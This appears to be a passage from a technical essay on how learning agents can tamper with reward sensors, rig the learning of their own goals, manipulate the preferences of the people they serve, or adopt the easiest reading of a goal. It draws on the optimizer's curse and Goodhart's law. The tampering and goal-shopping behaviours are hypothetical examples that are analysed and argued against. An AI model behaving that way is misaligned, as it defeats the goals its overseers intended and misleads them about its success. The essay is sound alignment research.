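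The agent would reason the same way in any game. Once it sees a reward $r$ in some state, it rules out every reading that gives the state a different value, so its estimate of the state's value is always exactly $r$. An agent that learns its goal from rewards, with no further restriction, therefore behaves like an agent that wants rewards. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a related result for agents that act over many steps in a world they can only partly observe. If tampering yields a higher reward than the agent could get without it, a reward-maximising agent does best to tamper as soon as it can, whatever it believes about the state of the world.

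Everitt and Hutter prevent this by comparing two predictions. For each state $s$, the agent has a probability $B(r \mid s)$ that its sensor will show the reward $r$, and a probability $C(r \mid s)$ that the true goal assigns the value $r$ to that state. It calculates $C(r \mid s)$ from the probabilities $C(u)$ of the readings. After an honest loss, $C$ gives probability 1/3 to a reward of 1 and 2/3 to a reward of −1. After a loss with the sensor fixed at 1, $B$ gives probability 1 to a reward of 1. The agent may take only actions for which the two predictions agree in every state that might result. This rule excludes the tampering plan without requiring the designers to describe tampering to the agent.

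The proof is short. After seeing the reward $r$ in state $s$, the agent's new probability for reading $u$ is $C(u)\,C(r \mid s, u)/C(r \mid s)$. Before the agent acts, its expected value for this probability is the average over all possible rewards, with each reward weighted by $B(r \mid s)$. For a permitted action, $B(r \mid s)$ equals $C(r \mid s)$, so the weight cancels the denominator and leaves

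$$C(u) \sum_r C(r \mid s, u) = C(u)$$

because the probabilities that a reading gives to the possible rewards add up to 1. Permitted actions therefore conserve expected ethics, and the value of an action reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_u C(u)\,u(s)$$

The observed reward no longer appears, so the agent has nothing to gain from changing it. Losing is now worth $2/3 \times (-1) + 1/3 \times 1 = -1/3$, and the agent plays for the neutral position. It can still learn from the rewards it sees. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look shouldn't change what you believe about the milk, but seeing milk should. Tampering with the sensor is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

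They also ran a computer experiment with 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four sensor settings. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3, and the sensor could be honest, reverse the sign of every reward, always show −3 or always show 3. There were ten possible goals, and the agent could move to any state. A reward-seeking agent always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at 3. The restricted agent first had to work out its probabilities for the ten goals from its reward predictions in two states with honest sensors. Under most settings of the experiment, it could then enter only states with honest sensors. The experiment confirms the algebra in a world small enough to check exhaustively, but it doesn't show how an agent would apply the test in a world with too many states to list.

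The restriction also permits some tampering that would mislead the agent. Everitt and Hutter write that the chess player could permissibly use a sensor that swaps 1 and −1. Under their definition, this is true in the neutral position, where both readings give 0, but not after a loss. After a loss, the swapped sensor would show 1 with probability 2/3, while $C$ gives it 1/3. If the two readings were equally probable, both figures would be 1/2 and the swapped sensor would satisfy the restriction. An agent using it would then learn the opposite of its true goal. Everitt and Hutter reply to such cases that an agent with no incentive to tamper is unlikely to bother.

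That reply is reasonable in their setting, in which the agent acts once, receives one reward and stops. Longer sequences are harder because the agent will act on what it learns. If it acted at each step on its current probabilities, it would later pursue a different mixture of goals than it does now. It would then have a reason to avoid learning, as the naive agent in "Cake or Death" does, and might even remove its own ability to learn. Everitt and Hutter avoid this conflict by designing their agent to judge its actions by the probabilities it will have after the reward, but they leave the extension to many steps open.

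Their theorem also assumes that $B$ and $C$ agree whenever the sensor is honest. $B$ is a prediction about a physical device and $C$ is a belief about a goal, so they don't automatically match. They describe how to derive $C$ from $B$ when there are finitely many possible goals and the designer knows a few states in which the sensor is honest, but they don't know how much a slight mismatch would matter. A mismatch is more likely when an agent has just adopted a new ontology, because it has had to rebuild its list of readings.

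Evidence also cannot rule out a percept reading such as "the number on the sensor should be high", because every reward is consistent with it, whether or not the reward is accurate. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such readings might start with prior probabilities too small to affect the agent's choices.

### Which parent to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn their goal over many steps while pursuing it. In their running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 if the child's goal is banking, and becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1 if the goal is medicine. The child always learns the goal this way, but whether the child can abuse the method depends on what the parents would say.

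| What the parents would say | Kind of learning | What the child can do |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the same answer, with "banker" and "doctor" equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Find out a fact that is already settled |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Change which goal it gets, but not the odds |
| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | Choose its own goal |

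Learning is uninfluenceable if the right goal depends only on facts about the world, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it. Learning is unriggable if no plan changes the goal the agent should expect, on average, to end up with. Otherwise it is riggable. All uninfluenceable learning is unriggable. Unriggability is close to Armstrong's first version of conservation of expected ethics.

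The converse fails when the parents answer independently. Suppose the right career were a fact about the world, and consider a world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain that "banker" is right, while a child who asks the father becomes certain that "doctor" is right. For both children to be correct, the same world would need two different right careers, which is impossible.

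An unriggable agent can still change its goal to one that is easier to satisfy. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess player whose colour depends on a coin toss. It plays white and wants white to win if the coin lands heads, and it plays black and wants black to win if the coin lands tails. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its goal without changing its colour. The probability that its goal is "white wins" is 1/2 either way, so the learning is unriggable. But the agent will reverse its goal, because losing at chess is much easier than winning. The stricter condition rules this out because, given heads, the probability that the goal is "white wins" is 1 if the agent leaves its goal alone and 0 if it reverses it.

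Armstrong and colleagues also prove that any unriggable learning process has an uninfluenceable equivalent, if one allows a large enough set of possible worlds. Both processes produce the same average goal after every sequence of events, so the same behaviour is best under both. However, the equivalent process may need goals that nobody proposed. In the example of the parents who answer independently, this process assigns a child whose parents would both say "banker" a goal worth 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. If the parents would disagree, the goal is half of each. A child who has heard only the mother say "banker" can't tell these two worlds apart, and the average of the two goals is the ordinary banker's goal. The theorem therefore shows only that the chess player's moves would also be best under some contrived goal that the player can't influence, which doesn't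 make its behaviour acceptable.

Riggable learning can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose the mother would say "banker", the father would say "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child asks the mother and gets $10 - 1 = 9$, because asking the father would lead to only 1. But under the banker's goal alone, asking the father is worth 10 and asking the mother 9. Under the doctor's goal alone, asking the father is worth 1 and asking the mother 0. By asking the mother in order to change its goal, the child ends up 1 worse off under either goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with unriggable learning never does this, and that any riggable learning process would lead to it for some other choice of goals.

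To see these effects in a learning program, they trained agents with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move by trial and error, and repeated each training run 1,000 times. The child moves on a grid of twelve squares, with money one step north of the starting square, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Before asking either parent, the child gives each career a probability of 0.5.

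They compared this ordinary agent with a "counterfactual" one, whose goal is whatever the mother would have told it if it had gone straight to her, even if it never goes. They treated the mother's answer as the correct one. The table gives the value of the policies the agents learned.

| What the parents would say | Counterfactual agent | Ordinary agent, by its own estimate | Ordinary agent, by the mother's answer |
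|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both "doctor" | 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to hear what it already expects, then walks back to the money. The second row is the clearest case of an agent protecting an easy goal. Both parents would say "doctor", and the agent behaves as if it knew this, so it asks neither. It goes straight to the money, values that at half of 10, and estimates its success at 4.9 after subtracting 0.1 for the step. Judged by the answer either parent would have given, it has achieved nothing and lost 0.1.

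The third row is weaker evidence. The ordinary agent asks the father because he is nearer, not because he is more likely to say "banker". It scores badly only because the experimenters decided that the mother's answer counts. If the father's answer had counted, the ordinary agent would have scored 5.2 and the counterfactual agent, which asks the mother, would have scored 2.25. So a rule based on what the agent would have heard also requires someone to decide whom it would have asked.

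Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent runs. To make the learning uninfluenceable, designers would have to settle many things in advance, including what "asking" and "parent" mean. Those words would also need translating if the agent's ontology changed.

### Clarifying a goal without steering it

An agent often expects to do better after thinking about its goal, and this alone doesn't show that it has been shopping. London and Mohseni (2025) prove in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that it should expect this. They use the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, which Demski recommends for goals that outlast a change of ontology. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange. At first, each sees only two options, dividing it or fighting for it. On reflection, they notice several ways to divide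 it, one of which suits both because the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind.

London and Mohseni's refinement reflection principle requires an option's present value to equal the average value the agent expects it to have after reflection. Suppose "divide the orange" is worth 0.5 to the arborist. She expects to discover two equally likely ways of dividing it, one worth 0.8 and the other 0.2, but doesn't yet know which is which. The average is 0.5, so the principle holds. But once she can tell them apart, she can choose the one worth 0.8. The same reasoning shows that free reflection has a strictly positive expected value whenever the agent thinks it might find a difference between the versions of its best option.

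If she could also choose how much to value each version, she would set both at 0.8 or higher, which would raise the average above 0.5 and break the principle. An honest agent gains by choosing better actions, whereas a shopper also raises the values it uses to judge them.

Because the principle concerns the values of actions and not the probabilities of goals, it also rules out Armstrong's mixed statements. Before the agent asks, baking is worth 1 on average, since cake has an even chance of being the right goal and the agent can bake two cakes on average. If the source will say "the moral value is the easy one", baking will be worth 3 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 1.5. If the source will say "the hard one", the average is 0.5. Both averages differ from 1, so both statements violate the principle. However, London and Mohseni assume the principle as a requirement of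 rationality and do not explain how to make an agent obey it. They also limit their theory to cases in which the agent specifies commitments it already has, and exclude experiences that change what it cares about.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that can change the preferences of the person they serve. In one example, Bob doesn't want a program to show him conspiracy theories, but he would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The program scores −100 the first time it shows him one and 100 each time afterwards, as long as it keeps showing them. A program that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will make him a conspiracy theorist if it plans for three steps or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases with two possible sets of preferences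 and no way back from the second. If the person would be more satisfied in the long run after the change, a program that plans far enough ahead will cause it.

The owner of the warm room wanted warm air all along, so the agent could in principle get the answer right, but Bob's case may not have a right answer. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers also fit a story in which the influence seems welcome, so the mathematics alone can't determine which of Bob's preferences should count.

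They compare eight rules for deciding this and find fault with all of them. One rule judges everything by the person's original preferences, so the program has no direct reason to change them. But this rule can fail someone like Derek, an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A program that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes. Another rule uses the preferences the person would have had without the program, much as the counterfactual agent uses the answer it would have heard, and it can have the same result for Derek. A further rule allows only plans that the person would rate at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they might come to have, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

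*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes a cap on how far a system may shift a person's preferences in one step, and a budget for the total shift over a period. The cap applies even to changes whose direction the agent can't predict, which conservation of expected ethics allows. A good teacher might exceed the cap by changing a student's interests a great deal, even if neither of them could have predicted how. A program that nudged Bob a little each week in the same direction could stay under the cap and continue until it used up its budget.

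## Selection bias across many candidate readings

An agent can misjudge how well it is doing even if it doesn't tamper with the evidence about its goal. Suppose it has several readings of its goal, and each gives a rough estimate of what a plan is worth. Some estimates will be too high and some too low, so an agent that relies on the most favourable one will usually overestimate the plan's value, even if no single reading tends to overestimate. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

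### The optimizer's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider a decision maker with $n$ options. Option $i$ has a true value $\mu_i$, the value she would arrive at with unlimited time, money and computing power. She can do only a limited study, which gives her an estimate $V_i$. Smith and Winkler assume the estimates are unbiased, meaning the error in each averages out to zero. She then picks the option with the highest estimate.

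Let $k$ be the option she picks and $m$ the option that is really best. Then

$$V_k - \mu_k \;\ge\; V_m - \mu_k \;\ge\; V_m - \mu_m$$

The left inequality holds because $k$ has the highest estimate, and the right one because $m$ has the highest true value. The last term averages zero because the estimate of $m$ is unbiased. So the first term, her disappointment, averages at least zero, and more than zero if some other option's estimate sometimes exceeds that of $m$.

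Bidders for a contract face a similar problem, the winner's curse. If they all make errors in estimating the cost, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated it and may lose money on the job.

Suppose that an agent's goal has an intended meaning, under which a plan is worth $W$. The plan's expected utility under each admissible reading equals $W$ plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If the plans are equally good, the highest expected utility across all plans and readings overstates $W$, on average, by the amounts below. The figures in the "independent" column for up to ten readings are Smith and Winkler's, and the rest follow from the same assumptions.

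| Number of readings | Errors independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.75 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.79 |

A shopper chooses the plan as well as the reading, which makes the overestimate larger. With three equally good plans and one reading, an agent overstates the value of its chosen plan by 0.85. With three plans and ten readings, it picks the highest of 30 estimates, and overstates the value by about 2.04 if all 30 errors are independent.

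Correlation between the errors reduces the effect. If every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, each error is the sum of a part that all the readings share and a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers every verdict equally, so it doesn't affect which is highest. Only the readings' own parts matter. Their standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so each figure in the "independent" column is multiplied by that factor.

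Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, whose estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so choosing the higher estimate causes no bias. If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is always too high.

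When a plan resembles things the agent has already done, it will get similar verdicts under each admissible reading of the goal, so selecting the highest verdict will add little bias. The verdicts are more likely to differ for an unfamiliar plan, so an agent that selects the highest one will tend to overrate the plans it has least experience with.

### Bad estimates and bad choices

According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, the curse is that the optimizer overestimates how good the result will be, not that it makes bad decisions. When the plans are equally good, the agent loses nothing whichever one it chooses.

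When the plans differ, shopping can produce better choices than using a single reading. Suppose plan A is worth one standard deviation more than plan B. An agent that consults one reading prefers A about 76% of the time. A shopper with ten independent readings compares the highest verdict on A with the highest verdict on B, and prefers A about 89% of the time. The shopper overstates both plans by similar amounts, so most of the overstatement cancels. But an agent that averages the ten verdicts on each plan prefers A about 99% of the time, and its estimate of A's value is unbiased.

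The overestimate does more damage when the agent compares its plan with something whose value it knows. A shopper with ten readings and two plans that are each worth 0 expects well over 1.5, so it would turn down a guaranteed gain of 1. It would also see little reason to pay to ask what its goal meant, like the shopper with the coin in a sealed box.

Choosing well doesn't remove the overestimate either. Smith and Winkler simulated a decision maker choosing among three options whose true values lay one standard deviation apart. She picked the best option 73% of the time but overestimated the value of her choice by 0.54 on average. When the options were two standard deviations apart, she picked the best one 92% of the time and still overestimated by 0.21. These averages come from *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which replaced the originally published 0.22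 and 0.05 after a reader found an error in the simulation.

### Correcting the estimates by shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with what the decision maker believed before the study. If the true values are normally distributed around $m$ with variance $\tau^2$, and an estimate has error variance $s^2$, Bayes' rule gives a corrected estimate

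$$\hat\mu = m + w\,(V - m), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

This is called shrinkage, because it moves each estimate towards $m$, and moves the noisier ones further. The decision maker then picks the option with the highest $\hat\mu$. If her beliefs are correct, $\hat\mu$ is the average true value of an option given everything she has seen. Her choice depends only on what she has seen, so the estimate for the option she picks is right on average.

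*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) includes a short proof that these choices are also at least as good on average as choices based on the raw estimates. When every estimate is equally noisy and the options share $m$ and $\tau$, shrinkage doesn't change the options' order, so the choice stays the same and only the expectation improves.

A comment on the forum post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example in which shrinkage changes the choice. Ten boxes contain gold coins, and each is labeled with an estimate of how many. The first box's label is 50, with no error. Each of the other nine labels is the true number plus the result of one 20-sided die minus the result of another. Those labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54.

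The nine noisy labels average 48.6 and have a variance of about 71.5. The dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5. That leaves about 5 for real differences between the boxes, so $w$ is about 5/71.5, or 0.07. The corrected estimate for the box labelled 60 is

$$48.6 + 0.07 \times (60 - 48.6) \approx 49.4$$

which is less than 50, so the first box is the better choice. In fact, each of the nine boxes contained 45 coins. This calculation takes $m$ and $\tau$ from the estimates themselves, as a statistician does in a hierarchical model.

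Shrinkage needs more care when several readings produce verdicts on the same plan. Suppose the plan's intended value has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and each of ten verdicts has an independent error with variance 1. A shopper that keeps only the highest verdict and shrinks it as if it were the only one uses $w = 0.5$, which reduces the average overestimate from 1.54 to 0.77. To remove the bias entirely, it has to use all ten verdicts, and the correct estimate is their average multiplied by 10/11.

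The correction also depends on the agent's prior beliefs. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, asks where the decision maker should get these probability distributions. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) examines estimates from experiments. When the prior is exactly right, no other method should do better, but a prior that expects small effects shrinks the estimates too much when the true effects are large. An agent that has just adopted a new ontology has little experience to base a prior on when evaluating plans it could not previously describe.

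Another method needs two independent sets of estimates but no prior. The decision maker uses one set to choose an option and the other to predict its value. An agent with ten readings could use five to choose a plan and the other five to predict its value. If the errors are independent and unbiased, the prediction will be correct on average, although the agent will choose less well than if it had used all ten. If the ten readings share a mistake, the prediction from the second five will contain it too.

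*Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction depends on whether the decision maker wants to choose the best option or to know how good the chosen one is. A company that has tested several versions of a product may only need to launch the best one, or may also need to forecast what it will earn.

### When there is no intended value

The calculations so far assume that the plan has an intended value $W$, which the readings estimate. Smith and Winkler make a similar assumption about their options. They mention the objection that "true values" are subjective and depend on what the decision maker knows. In their setting, though, a complete analysis would still produce one number for each option, whereas a complete analysis of a goal may leave several readings possible.

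In the warm room example, suppose the owner meant "keep the room warm" as warm air throughout the room (R1). Warming the thermometer then has an intended value of −0.02. An agent that adopts the reading "the thermometer shows a high temperature" (R3) expects 0.98, so its estimate is 1.00 too high. Because of this estimation error, the owner comes home to a cold room. Asking the owner would have revealed the error.

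The promise to look after every person in a district is different if it is indeterminate whether chimpanzees count as persons, because nobody involved ever considered the question and nothing they said or did settles it. Someone who decides that chimpanzees don't count, and then looks after every human in the district, does as well as she expected under the reading she chose. Shrinkage has nothing to correct, because there is no intended answer about chimpanzees that could make her estimate too high.

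Suppose an agent adopts the reading $r$ and carries out the plan $a$. Judged by $r$, its average surprise is

$$E[U_r] - EU_r(a) = 0$$

if its model of the world is accurate, however many readings it considered before choosing $r$. The optimizer's curse appears only when something else replaces $U_r$ in the first term, such as the intended utility.

The agent can still be disappointed by its own standard if it is unsure how easy each reading is to satisfy. Suppose three readings are equally easy, and its estimates of their attainable values have independent normal errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The reading that looks easiest will then look about 0.085 better than it is, on average. This is the original curse, with readings as the options.

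If more evidence would favour one reading, the uncertainty is a matter of estimation. For example, the owner's old letters, or a conversation with the owner, might rule out R3. If the goal is indeterminate, several readings would remain tied even with all the evidence. A single goal can contain both kinds of uncertainty. The owner may clearly have meant the air and not the thermometer, without ever having thought about whether the air behind the wardrobe counts. An agent that adopts R3 is then mistaken, but one that ignores the air behind the wardrobe is not. A shopper has an incentive to judge every such question indeterminate, since it could then take the easiest reading without making an error, so its own opinion about which questions are open is not reliable evidence.

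### Which Goodhart effects a search over readings produces

Goodhart's law holds that when people use a measure to control something, its link with what they care about tends to break down. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between a proxy and "a goal which the optimizer intends". By this definition, choosing a reading isn't a Goodhart effect when the goal is indeterminate. When there is an intended goal, the readings are proxies for it, and searching over them can produce all four variants that the paper describes.

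| Variant | Why the proxy fails | Familiar example | In the warm room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for noise | A basketball team drafts players on height alone | The agent relies on the highest of several noisy verdicts |
| Extremal | The relationship breaks down in unusual conditions | The tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk | "Nobody in the room should be cold" (R4), when the owner is on holiday |
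| Causal | The optimizer changes the proxy without changing the goal | A teacher raises pupils' grades by altering them | The agent tapes a heating pad to the thermometer |
| Adversarial | Another agent with different aims exploits the proxy | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones | A seller of heating pads suggests R3 |

*Goodhart Taxonomy*, the forum post that introduced the four types, identifies causal Goodhart by whether the problem disappears when one observes cases with a high proxy value without producing them. R3 is causal by this test, because the thermometer tracked the warmth of the room until the agent produced the high number itself. R4 is extremal when the owner goes on holiday, because the agent did nothing to empty the room. If the agent locks the owner out, that is a causal effect too.

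Manheim and Garrabrant write that regressional Goodhart "cannot be avoided", whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat and recommends "just use Bayes!" These claims are compatible because the highest value of any inexact measure will tend to overstate the goal, but an agent that knows how noisy the measure is can allow for that, for example by using Smith and Winkler's shrinkage. A critic in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* would exclude regressional Goodhart from Goodhart's law, because it seems to be only the unavoidable error of an imperfect correlation, while the law suggests that something unexpected goes wrong.

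Shrinkage doesn't cure the extremal variant, because it needs an estimate of the error. An agent would naturally get one by comparing each reading's past verdicts with how things turned out. In the warm room, R1, R3 and R4 agreed every day, so the measured error variance is zero for all three. Then

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + 0} = 1$$

and the corrected estimates are the same as the raw ones. The agent still expects 0.98 from warming the thermometer, because its records show only how the thermometer behaved when nobody had tampered with it. The causal variant defeats shrinkage for the same reason.

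Disagreement between readings can be a sign of this. Suppose three readings supposedly never err. Warming the thermometer is worth −0.02 under R1, −0.02 under R2 (warm air near the thermometer) and 0.98 under the third. They can't all be right about the owner's goal, so at least one has an error that the past didn't reveal. An agent that gave each reading a probability of 1/3 would value warming the thermometer at about 0.31 and heating the whole room at 0.70. This also uses probabilities to reduce an inflated value, but it works only because the agent still considered R1 and R2 possible.

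*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests a different remedy for the extremal variant, which is to choose an option whose proxy value is high but not so high that it lies far outside the conditions in which the proxy was reliable. In the warm room, that would mean preferring plans like the ones that worked before. The post recommends quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from, say, the best 5% of its usual options instead of taking the best one it can find. In the regressional variant, by contrast, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best choice. An agent that can't tell which variant it faces therefore doesn't know whether to choose that option.

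### Errors with heavy tails

The table at the start of this section assumes normal errors, which are rarely very large. Extreme values are more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, where the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows. Wealth is distributed this way. If two people have a combined fortune of ten billion dollars, one of them probably has nearly all of it, whereas two people with a combined height of four metres are probably both tall.

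Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a proxy $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is an error independent of it. An optimizer accepts only options whose $U$ exceeds a threshold, and the threshold keeps rising. If the error has sufficiently light tails and $V$ has no upper limit, the average $V$ of the accepted options grows without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and $V$ has a sufficiently lighter tail, that average falls back to what it was with no selection, because nearly every option that passes a high enough threshold does so because of a large error. They call this second result catastrophic Goodhart.

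Suppose most readings estimate a plan's value with a standard error of 1, but one in a hundred overstates it by 20. An agent with one reading has a 1% chance of a gross overestimate. An agent that searches 100 independent readings has a 63% chance of finding at least one gross overestimate, and its highest estimate will then be about 20 too high and almost useless for judging the plan. Shrinkage that assumes only normal errors, with $w = 0.5$, would leave an overestimate of about 10. An agent that knew about the rare gross errors could recognise an estimate of 20 as probably one of them and largely ignore it.

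Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. If success is worth at most 1 under every reading, no verdict can exceed 1, so astronomical errors are impossible. But the bound gives little protection against a trivial reading, whose verdict is already at the top of the range.

They also show that keeping an agent close to its usual behaviour may not help. A common safeguard penalises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agent's new and old behaviour, the measure de Blanc used to compare models. Suppose an agent raises the probability of a very rare outcome with proxy value $t$ to $10/t$. This adds about 10 to the average proxy value, whether the outcome is worth 1,000 and happens 1% of the time or is worth a million and happens 0.001% of the time. With a heavy-tailed proxy, the penalty shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows, so the agent can gain a high proxy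 value while hardly changing its behaviour.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether such errors occur in practice by examining two reward models, programs that learn from human judgments to score a language model's answers. They scored tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails, though one set of plots was ambiguous. They caution that light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove light-tailed errors, that the errors are probably not independent of the true value, and that future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

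Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. They write the proxy as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ the discrepancy. Let both be normal with mean zero, variances $a$ and $b$, and covariance $c$. If $a$ is greater than $b$, then for a high threshold $m$

$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

With $a = 4$ and $b = 1$, the goal averages about $0.8m$ if the goal and the proxy's error are independent. This average falls to about $0.71m$ when $c = 1$, meaning the proxy tends to overrate good options, and rises to about $m$ when $c = -1$. The goal keeps improving as the threshold rises, even though its correlation with the proxy among the remaining options falls to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart.

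Heavy-tailed discrepancies can be much more harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the goal and the proxy are negatively correlated among the options with the highest proxy values. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) concludes from such results that the relative thickness of the two tails mainly determines whether optimising a proxy helps, does nothing or does harm, but it notes that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions.

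Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example shows that the connection between goal and discrepancy matters too. The goal $G$ averages 1 before any selection, and the discrepancy is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when $G$ is smallest. Then

$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx \left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{b-1}$$

where $\eta$ is the smallest possible discrepancy and $b$ is now a number that is larger when the tail is lighter. With $\eta = 1$ and $b = 3$, an optimizer that accepts only options scoring above 20 gets an average of about 0.0025 of what it wanted, so it would have done far better by choosing at random. A lighter tail makes the result worse in this example, because an extreme discrepancy then occurs only when $G$ is even closer to zero. They constructed the example to show that this can happen and don't claim that it is typical. But R3 has the same pattern, since it gives its highest verdict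 to warming the thermometer, which does nothing for the room.

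## Is choosing the most attainable reading a rational error?

If nothing settles which reading of a goal is right, an agent that takes the easiest one and acts on it gets what it expected. It hasn't made an error of estimation, so any mistake must lie in the choice itself. A defender of interpretation shopping could argue that there is no mistake there either:

1. The admissible readings all preserve everything the old goal settled.
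2. When several options are tied on every count, a rational agent may take any of them.
3. How easy a reading is to satisfy is a fair way to break the tie.

If all three premises hold, the agent may take the easiest admissible reading. The agent also seems to pass the usual test of practical reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends, and taping a heating pad to a thermometer is a suitable means to getting a high number on it. The dispute is about how the agent came to have that end.

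### Whether agreement with the past exhausts the goal

The first premise depends on what the agent checks a reading against. In the warm room, the readings "the air is warm throughout the room" (R1), "the air near the thermometer is warm" (R2) and "the thermometer shows a high temperature" (R3) have agreed every day so far, so all three fit the agent's record. But the old goal also scored states that had never occurred. Suppose the old model allowed the thermometer to show a false "high" one time in a hundred. The model then included the possibility of a cold room with a high number on the thermometer. The old goal gave that possibility a utility of 0, even if it never happened, while R3 gives it 1. So R3 contradicts the old goal, and the agent can discover this by consulting its old model.

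R2 is harder to rule out in this way. The old model had a single temperature for the whole room, so it had no state in which the corner was warm and the far wall was cold. The agent may have other evidence, such as the owner's bed being at the far end. An agent that compares readings only with its old utility function will miss that evidence.

The defender can respond by making the test stricter, so that a reading is admissible only if it survives all the evidence. That makes the first premise true by definition, but then the agent can't tell which readings are admissible until it has looked at the evidence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) suggests that people often let their final goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are. Someone in that position has yet to find out what their goals are, and has no reason to think that the candidate that is easiest to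 satisfy is the right one.

### Picking among equals

The second premise has good support. *Picking and Choosing* (1977), by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, distinguishes two ways of taking an option. Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing* that people choose when they take an option because they prefer it, and pick when they are indifferent and take one anyway. Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a bowl of identical sweets, from which you may take only one. You have a reason to take a sweet, since you would rather have one than none, and it would be silly to go without just because you have no reason to prefer a particular one. This is a reply to Leibniz, who held that nobody can choose between things that are absolutely indifferent, because a choice needs a reason.

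The agent in the warm room is in a different position. Its readings may be equally plausible, but it ultimately has to choose an action, and the actions aren't equally good. The mixture rule makes this visible. An agent that follows it keeps every admissible reading, gives each a weight $w_r$, and takes the action with the highest weighted average:

$$EU_{\text{mix}}(a) = \sum_r w_r\,EU_r(a)$$

With equal weights, heating the whole room scores 0.70, heating the corner 0.57 and warming the thermometer 0.31. Heating the whole room scores highest because it satisfies all three readings, and the extra effort is small compared with the risk of achieving nothing.

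Heating the whole room stays best even if the weights are unequal, as long as R1 has a weight of at least 0.20 and R3 has no more than 0.72. An agent that warms the thermometer is therefore acting as if it were at least 72% sure that only a high number mattered.

A shopper isn't really picking, either. Its choice depends on a difference between the readings, since it would switch from R3 to R2 if someone moved the heating pad out of reach. Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, likewise distinguishes picking from selecting on brute desire, acting on a hunch and holding a formal lottery. An agent that picked one of the three readings at random and acted on it would average 0.53 on the mixture's scale, which is worse than following the mixture rule but better than shopping. A defence of picking therefore doesn't extend to the shopper.

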